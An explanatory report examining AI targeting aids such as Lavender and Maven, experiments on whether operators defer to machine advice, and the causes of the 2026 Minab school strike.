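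The military gave a fuller account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026). According to this account, a trained analyst must independently examine each proposed target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. Neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor an entry in Lavender can be the sole basis for a target. The IDF says the tools bring relevant intelligence to the analyst's attention and reduce errors.

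On civilian deaths, the IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike and do not permit approval by category. It told the Guardian that it considers nearby civilians when choosing munitions and that a clear majority of those it used were precision-guided. It added that unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces and that its aircraft calculate the release point to make them precise. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that Hamas places fighters and military assets among civilians, that its own strikes follow the rules of proportionality and precautions, and that it investigates exceptional incidents.

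Much of this reply describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks in 2023. Both accounts could be true if practice departed from the rules. An IDF spokesman also said that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) objected that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets. The military would answer that an analyst has to confirm each entry first, so this dispute also depends on whether analysts did so in practice.

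The military's statement that it doesn't use a system to predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a system that learned the features of known militants and rated other people by their resemblance to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He said the military had used the system in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people make the final decisions. He doesn't name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes, so he may have meant another program, but the program he described did predict who was a militant.

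### What other reporting supports

The thresholds are the best-supported part of the account. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, immediately after the 7 October attack, the military had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. According to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, this let them attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the militants were alone outside. The newspaper drew on a much broader range of evidence than six officers. Ynet reports that it reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 people, over 25 of whom had helped to approve strikes.

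The newspaper also found that the military had removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, according to the Broome Advertiser. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew might kill up to about 100 civilians. The army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had stayed within the law, The Forward reports. The monitoring group Airwars says in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that the newspaper used Airwars data, which included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, to show the effect of the change. These strikes show that very deadly attacks were common, but they don't show which targets came from Lavender.

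A rebuttal in The Cipher Brief argues that the New York Times made the thresholds look like quotas, when they show neither how many civilians a strike killed nor whether it was lawful. It argues, fairly, that a threshold only determines who may approve a strike, and that this officer must still weigh the case. But Abraham's sources said that nobody weighed individual cases when the target was junior. If they are right, officers treated the threshold as sufficient permission, whatever its official purpose. Whether that was lawful depends on the rules of proportionality.

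The Washington Post reported, according to Ynet's summary, that before the war analysts had to verify a finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target. Former officials said reports to commanders often did not show whether information came from a person or from AI, and one doubted that even the people writing the reports knew. Critics inside the military said the software misunderstood Arabic slang. The IDF told the newspaper that, if anything, the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

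Abraham's sources disagree about timing. Several said the authorisation to adopt Lavender's list came about two weeks into the war, and one said officers began to track everyone on it a few weeks after entering the first targets. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. If E. is right, most of those strikes came before the authorisation, when Lavender was officially still an auxiliary tool. B., however, spoke of thousands of people killed through the automated process. The testimony doesn't settle whether E. or B. is closer to the truth, and the number of deaths attributable to unchecked reliance on Lavender depends heavily on the answer.

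### Did reviewers have only seconds?

Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote, citing only the Washington Post's article, and treat the wider controversy as beyond the scope of their paper. Ynet's summary of the Post's article includes no review times.

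The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, B., describing his own work, and it covers only the check on the person. The decision as a whole may well have taken longer. B. said that permission to bomb was still subject to an examination of collateral damage, and choosing a weapon and waiting for the man to come home also took time. But these later steps concerned where the target was and who might die with him. If B.'s account is accurate and typical, nobody spent more than 20 seconds checking whether the target was a militant.

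Their other point, about accepted confidence levels, agrees with Abraham's account. His sources said that commanders accepted 90 percent accuracy and shortened the review because of it. The confidence level therefore explains the short check and is no reason to doubt that it happened.

### Points of agreement, and the records that could settle the rest

The officers and the military agree that analysts used both the Gospel and Lavender in the war in Gaza, that the tools directed the analysts' attention to particular sites and people, and that human approval was part of the process. They also agree that the rules of engagement changed after 7 October. They disagree mainly about matters that the military should have records of.

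| Disputed question | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did commanders tell staff to adopt Lavender's list? | The authorisation from October 2023 and any orders that changed it |
| Did analysts examine each target independently? | Software logs that show which evidence a reviewer opened, and for how long |
| What did 90 percent accuracy mean? | The sample, the cut-off in use, the definition of a correct entry and any later checks |
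| Did anyone weigh each strike individually? | Written assessments of military advantage and expected civilian deaths |
| How many people died because Lavender marked them? | Strike files that connect each target with the intelligence used to nominate him |

A military intelligence database could provide an independent test of the error rate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the database lists 47,653 Palestinians whom the army considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database exists. Intelligence sources said the names come from the groups' own captured documents, which the reporters could not verify.

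The military told Israel Hayom (2025) that the article's figures were wrong, and a critic quoted there objected that the database counts only militants confirmed dead by name. That objection applies to counting the dead, but an investigator could also use the database to test Lavender, by checking how many of the 37,000 people the system marked appear among the 47,653, dead or alive. Fighters missing from the captured documents would wrongly count as errors, and men who had left the groups years earlier might wrongly count as correct. Even so, the comparison would test Lavender against a source other than the analysts who approved it.

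## Do operators defer to the machine?

B., the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, worked under superiors who told him to accept the list. His testimony is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers do when they are free to refuse. Researchers have run experiments on this question for more than twenty years, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one simulated drone strike, most people changed their minds when a robot gave them random advice. In another experiment, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the participants could check for themselves.

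### Why people rely on a machine too much or too little

Checking takes effort, which people tend to avoid where they can. Suppose a full check of one target takes ten minutes and always reveals a mistake. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer spends, on average, 100 minutes checking for every error found. If the software improves until only one in 100 is wrong, that rises to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Each remaining error can still kill as many people, but looking for it feels more and more like a waste of time.

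Reviewers also learn to trust an aid that is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Knowing the rules doesn't fully protect against this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the 2024 paper, describes how Tesla's then president tested the company's driver-assistance software in 2016 and later wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while reading emails, which he knew was not a recommended use. He noticed the missed exits, but an analyst who approves a wrong target may never hear about it, so months without complaints can build unwarranted trust in the software.

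Time pressure makes both problems worse, because it removes the check and leaves the reviewer to choose between the machine's answer and a first impression. That choice depends partly on self-confidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites experiments by Chong and colleagues in which people with little confidence in their own ability relied on an AI system, while very confident people rejected its input even when they should have accepted it.

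A reviewer who lacks information can reasonably accept a tool's recommendations. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer has no other evidence, rejecting some entries at random won't improve the list, so accepting them all isn't a psychological mistake. It is still operator deference if the stakes call for a better check, but whoever set up a review without evidence is at fault.

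Some reviewers may also welcome a way to share the blame. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person who follows a machine's advice feels less responsible for the outcome.

Other factors make operators trust the machine less. People trust their own eyes because they have used them all their lives, and they tend to grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which a single failure heightened distrust of a normally very reliable system. The same analyst could therefore accept everything for a month, see one bad mistake, and then ignore good advice for the next month, and the average over both months might look like well-judged trust.

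### Two accidents with air-defence systems

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which are built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. The plane did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

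The inquiry also criticised the software's rule for recognising such missiles because it covered types from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have. A broader rule will match more friendly aircraft. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the decision aid. They add that an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

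Operators can also make errors that the machine's data contradicts, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter, and some said it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It attributed much of the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

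Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the Army ran the Patriot with a bias towards the system, while the Navy ran Aegis with a bias towards the human. Both services used highly automated air defences, so they attribute the difference to doctrine, training and certification. They say organisations have had some success in reducing automation bias, but accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

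The Vincennes does not fit algorithm aversion well, however. The crew seem to have misread or misreported the data because they already expected a fighter, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they read the altitude correctly and decided the computer was wrong. They could have accepted a wrong classification just as readily if it had matched their fears. The Patriot crew also expected an attack, and the software's wrong classification matched that expectation. Telling crews to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado.

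### Early experiments

Around the time of the Patriot accidents, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which of the many missiles already in the air to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the software should recommend a missile.

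The participants were 64 engineering students who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on reading the display, which six others failed. Each student worked through two scenarios on paper, using a grid that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. In one scenario, the grid also showed the computer's rating of each missile. For half of the students, this rating pointed to the wrong missile because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

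The computer's ratings made students faster, whether or not the ratings were correct, but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Students given a wrong rating did make more mistakes than those given a correct one, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2.4 percent of the time if the quality of the advice didn't matter. But the students with the wrong rating also had an extra piece of intelligence to fit in, which may have made their task harder. Cummings and Guerlain say the test does not establish cause and effect, but they still left the recommendation out of their next prototype.

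This experiment is useful for understanding targeting because its algorithm made the same kind of error that an outdated entry in a target database produces. The algorithm calculated correctly but lacked a fact. The students had that fact in front of them, and some still chose the computer's missile.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested four decision aids with eighteen people in a "sensor to shooter" simulation. Participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy. One aid only organised the relevant information, while the other three ranked or recommended choices. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

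Correct advice saved time. At 80 percent reliability, the aids' mistakes reduced accuracy more when the aids recommended a decision than when they only organised information. At 60 percent, mistakes harmed accuracy with both types. This fits with learned trust, since people who get fairly reliable recommendations have less reason to check the raw data. However, the study had only 18 participants, and even the more reliable aids were wrong far more often than a military would normally want.

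Deference was much stronger in an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot, physically present or on a screen, then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their decision.

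When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, so they had some reason to take the task seriously. But once the symbol disappeared from the picture, they could not check their answer and had only a fading memory and a confident-sounding robot to go on. An analyst who sees only a name and a score is in a similar position, except that the score is normally better than random.

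### From 9,000 adults to 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn found, as they had expected, that reliance on AI varied with people's knowledge and experience of it. Those with the least were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they have learned. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make deference worse by making sceptical people overconfident. Reliance also varied with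 the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how much testing the researchers said the aid had been through.

The experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used the same task. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

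Participants first learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In five easier rounds, they could see enough to find the right answer from a guide. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

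The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice themselves:

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

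The last row is higher because it leaves out the rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of the 516 cadet rounds should have had wrong advice, and 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8 percent. The same calculation for the public gives 18 percent. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, which accounts for the small remaining difference. Its estimates have fairly wide margins of error, from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

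Even the higher figures leave out some wrong answers. A cadet who misidentified the plane and then received wrong advice had no need to switch, so the study didn't count the result as automation bias. In practice rounds, the cadets had been right 77 percent of the time and members of the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about 10 percent of the time, and members of the public about 35 percent. The public's rate is closer to what Holbrook and colleagues found.

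Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the 44 percent rejection figure is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. It probably counts every round in which a cadet didn't switch answers, even if the first answer already matched the advice. If about 258 cadet rounds had right advice, the 229 "rejections" would be 89 percent of them, which is implausible for people whose own first answers were mostly right. The total number of rounds also supports this explanation. Four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. Counting only disagreements would have left far fewer. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence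 in one's first answer.

### Did training protect the cadets?

The experiment didn't assign anyone to training, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the groups. Cadets do learn about AI at West Point, which made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. But Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the researchers and presents the difference as an effect of training.

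Kahn and colleagues' own statistical model gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. If it did, more knowledgeable people within each group should also have made fewer errors, but once the model controlled for group, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Neither did trust in AI or practice scores. The cadets may instead have tried harder, or military life may select for people who stick to their decisions. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying a plane by its wings is the same task in either year, which is true, but people's attitudes to computer advice may have changed.

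Michael Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today. He sees it as an example of what training might achieve. The cadets were also about 22 years old and had never worked in a targeting cell.

One result suggests that even operators with better general knowledge would depend on what they are told about a system's reliability. The cadets barely distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). In the experiment, that description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. But officers who hear that a program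 is 90 percent accurate are also relying on what they are told, and their trust will be misplaced if the figure is wrong.

The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. It couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. So it can't show whether an analyst would notice an outdated record that Maven had failed to flag.

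### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026). They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either the software or human intelligence officers. The project's description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, calls the method an experimental survey and asks whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective.

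In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in a study of strike approvals. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky argues that the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations risks becoming conventional wisdom without enough evidence, because legal and ethical scholars repeat it so often. He also warns that his findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

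The sample is far larger than in most research on soldiers, and the participants came from a military that uses such systems, so the result is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a human's. The abstract and Shereshevsky's account don't establish whether the participants would catch a machine's mistakes. Both report how willing they were to approve strikes, and neither mentions a test of whether they could tell right targets from wrong ones.

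Distrust alone doesn't make a target list more accurate. Suppose ten of 100 proposed targets are wrong, and distrust leads reviewers to approve 70 percent of the list instead of 80 percent. If they can't tell which targets are wrong, they will on average prevent one more wrong strike and give up nine correct ones. Algorithm aversion of this kind slightly reduces the number of strikes, but it doesn't pick out the wrong targets, which is what people expect of human review when they call it a safeguard.

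The researchers also tried "explainable AI", which shows users some of the reasons for a recommendation. With more detailed information, the difference between the AI and human groups disappeared. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. They may have, but a higher approval rate isn't enough to show it. If explanations make people more likely to approve right and wrong targets alike, they add wrong strikes along with right ones. The benefit depends on whether explanations are less convincing when the target is wrong. In Airwars' story, the baker's contacts and movements resembled a soldier's, so an accurate list of the reasons for his score would have made the mistake more convincing.

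Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that also found mixed effects. Design helped most when it led users to assess the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

### An Australian simulation in which the labels made no difference

In a 2024 experiment by Dobos and colleagues, 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, phone or camera approached friendly soldiers. Participants clicked a mouse to shoot and were ordered to do so only on positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, with correct labels in some and wrong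 ones in others.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and suggest this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. They also think participants trusted their own view of the scene more than the labels.

Wrong labels did not measurably mislead anyone, but people who ignore a machine's advice also keep making mistakes it could correct. In one set of clips, participants did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published model works like an ordinary logistic regression, its numbers imply that in the higher-resolution clips participants made the right decision about 93 percent of the time with a rifle and only about 29 percent of the time with a camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. An accurate label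 should prevent this error, but correct labels did not detectably do so.

The study is also too small to rule out moderate effects. The 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the researchers split between two sets of clips and two levels of resolution. In one of these groups, the margin of error for the effect of correct labels runs from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. So the labels didn't dominate the participants' decisions, but they may have had some influence.

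### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different chances to check the machine's advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Evidence besides the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | A memory of a picture seen briefly | Most reversed their decision when a robot disagreed at random |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students | A data grid and a briefing | More mistakes when the computer's rating was wrong |
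| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | A picture and a guide, with seven or ten seconds to look | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence about the proposed strike, with more detail in one version | Less approval for AI intelligence, unless it came with more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | A video of the person | No detectable effect of labels |

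People stuck to their own judgement most when they could see the person or aircraft, and least when they had only their memory. This comparison is rough, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their measures and how much participants knew about the aid. But it makes sense that advice matters more to people with little other information. Results from one stage of targeting may therefore not carry over to another. An analyst checking a yellow box around a truck can look at the truck itself, like the Australian trainees, whereas an analyst checking whether a man belongs to an armed group can't see that from a photograph.

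Stakes also matter, but people respond to the stakes they perceive. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on AI when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks in Gaza, a strike on a junior militant could also kill 15 or 20 civilians, but officers treated the militant as too unimportant to spend much time on. An experiment presents each strike as a decision worth thinking about, but an officer with thousands of names waiting may not see it that way.

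A higher volume of proposals can offset reviewers' distrust of software. Suppose reviewers approve 80 of 100 proposals from human analysts. If software then produces 500 proposals and the reviewers, trusting it less, approve only 70 percent, they approve 350, more than four times as many strikes as before. Algorithm aversion in an experiment is therefore compatible with a large increase in both strikes and mistaken strikes.

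Orders may matter more than any of these findings. Every experiment described here let participants choose whether to accept the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they would attribute the resulting errors to senior decisions rather than to an operator's automation bias. B. described a procedure of this kind, so the Israeli experiment doesn't refute his account.

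### What a short survey cannot reproduce

Learned trust takes time to develop, and half of the survey participants at West Point finished within 12 minutes. Participants saw ten aircraft, and about half of the advice they received was wrong. Targeting officers develop trust under different conditions. They may see dozens of proposals in a shift, day after day, and most of the proposals may be right. They may also be tired, under pressure for more targets and worried about colleagues in the field, and nobody may tell them afterwards which approvals were mistakes.

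Researchers can't easily fix this by using a more realistic error rate. If only 10 percent of the advice had been wrong, the 516 cadet rounds would have included about 52 chances to follow a wrong recommendation. At the rate the study found, the cadets would have made about four such errors, too few for a useful comparison with civilians. Making half the advice wrong solves the statistical problem, but attentive participants would soon learn to doubt it. If people check less when an aid is nearly always right, as Lyell and Coiera found, such surveys will tend to underestimate how often experienced reviewers let its rare mistakes through.

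The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because targeting staff know their area and sources and may have learned where a particular program tends to fail. They can sometimes ask for another image or call a colleague, which no participant in these experiments could do. Kahn and colleagues propose further studies with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. They also suggest that laboratory experiments with whole teams could test the effect of procedures under which people are told to trust the software.

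## What role did AI play in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab?

American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, most likely because a US intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site as a target and that some officers trusted its recommendations too much. Some staff reportedly also expected the software to warn them about old information, whereas the experiments on deference mostly tested whether people follow a machine's wrong advice. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

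### An old record of a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Its site was originally part of the IRGC's naval base in Minab. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence went up separating the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls became visible. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

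The rest of the site remained in military use. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Analysts therefore had good reason to keep the base on a target list, but they needed to remove the school from that list.

One analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times after it was first classified, but nobody corrected the database. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

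An agency is supposed to keep each entry in the database current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that responsibility for the Minab entry probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had given Iran's navy less attention.

A no-strike list might have caught the mistake, but it was also out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the news agency AP that this was well known there. He said the center's work to update the list stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. It is unclear whether the update would have reached Minab before the war.

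### About 1,000 targets on the first day

The United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists, according to the Israeli military. Staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. The Washington Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of them, but a former senior defence official said he would be surprised if it was not already on a list.

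Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people usually review a target of this kind again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack to confirm that it is still legitimate. Three people familiar with vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is right, told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again because the campaign was so fast and large. US doctrine makes formal vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried out formal vetting.

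Officials also disagree about what the attackers thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post that it was an approved target and that staff had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the two. Officers may have mistaken the school for a factory and hit the building they intended, or they may have meant to hit the depot and had the wrong location. The New York Times' account fits the first explanation better, because its sources said the DIA's data labelled the school building itself as a military target.

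The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, and a satellite image taken about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But a father who lost two sons told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

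Explosions struck at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school. A video shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses them.

### How many people died

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the first evening | At least 108, probably an undercount |
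| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, then 168 |
| Iranian officials | At least 175 |
| Airwars | 157 people identified by name, of whom 123 were children; 157 to 168 in total |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, of whom 123 were children |
| A separate UN communication in July | At least 168, not given as a final count |

Airwars' list provides the most reliable minimum count because others can check the names. All the children on it were 13 or younger. The 34 adults include 26 school staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. The UN mission's figures match Airwars', so the two may share evidence and can't safely be treated as independent counts.

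Some of the other differences between the reported death tolls may come from mistakes in repeating the figures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 people in total, while AP reports that state media put the total at 168. Foreign journalists could not reach the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and many of the remains were unrecognisable.

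### Human error or AI error?

Journalists' sources gave different causes as the inquiry went on. The New Arab relays a CNN report from July. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, Bloomberg's September report, which was based on accounts from people involved in the internal review.

| Published | Account | Cause, according to the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | Outdated DIA data that nobody double-checked. New technology was unlikely to be the cause |
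| 18 March | Albergotti, for Semafor | Human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school |
| July | CNN | Officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" |
| September | Bloomberg | Flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI |

The officials who played down AI's role in March spoke less than two weeks after the strike, and said they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. Reliance on software might be part of the reason. Their statement is good evidence that no program invented the target, but weaker evidence about how people treated a program's output.

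Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images in great detail. That is plausible, but in the procedure he describes, reviewers send a target for such a comparison only when they have noticed something odd. A reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to suspect that the target had changed.

A similar mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and wrongly concluded that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. The Belgrade case shows that old data and misplaced trust between organisations can cause such a strike without AI, but AI may still have made the 2026 strike more likely.

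"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" are also more compatible explanations than the headlines suggest, because people both failed to update the record and decided how much to rely on a platform that used it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call in Minab. He was probably right, but nobody had seriously claimed otherwise. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg did not report that software had ordered the attack.

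### What Maven and Claude did

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Bloomberg's sources said that the Minab site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. They also said that work on proposed target lists now took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

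Other accounts give the software a smaller role. The New York Times' sources said officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the school. Albergotti writes that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

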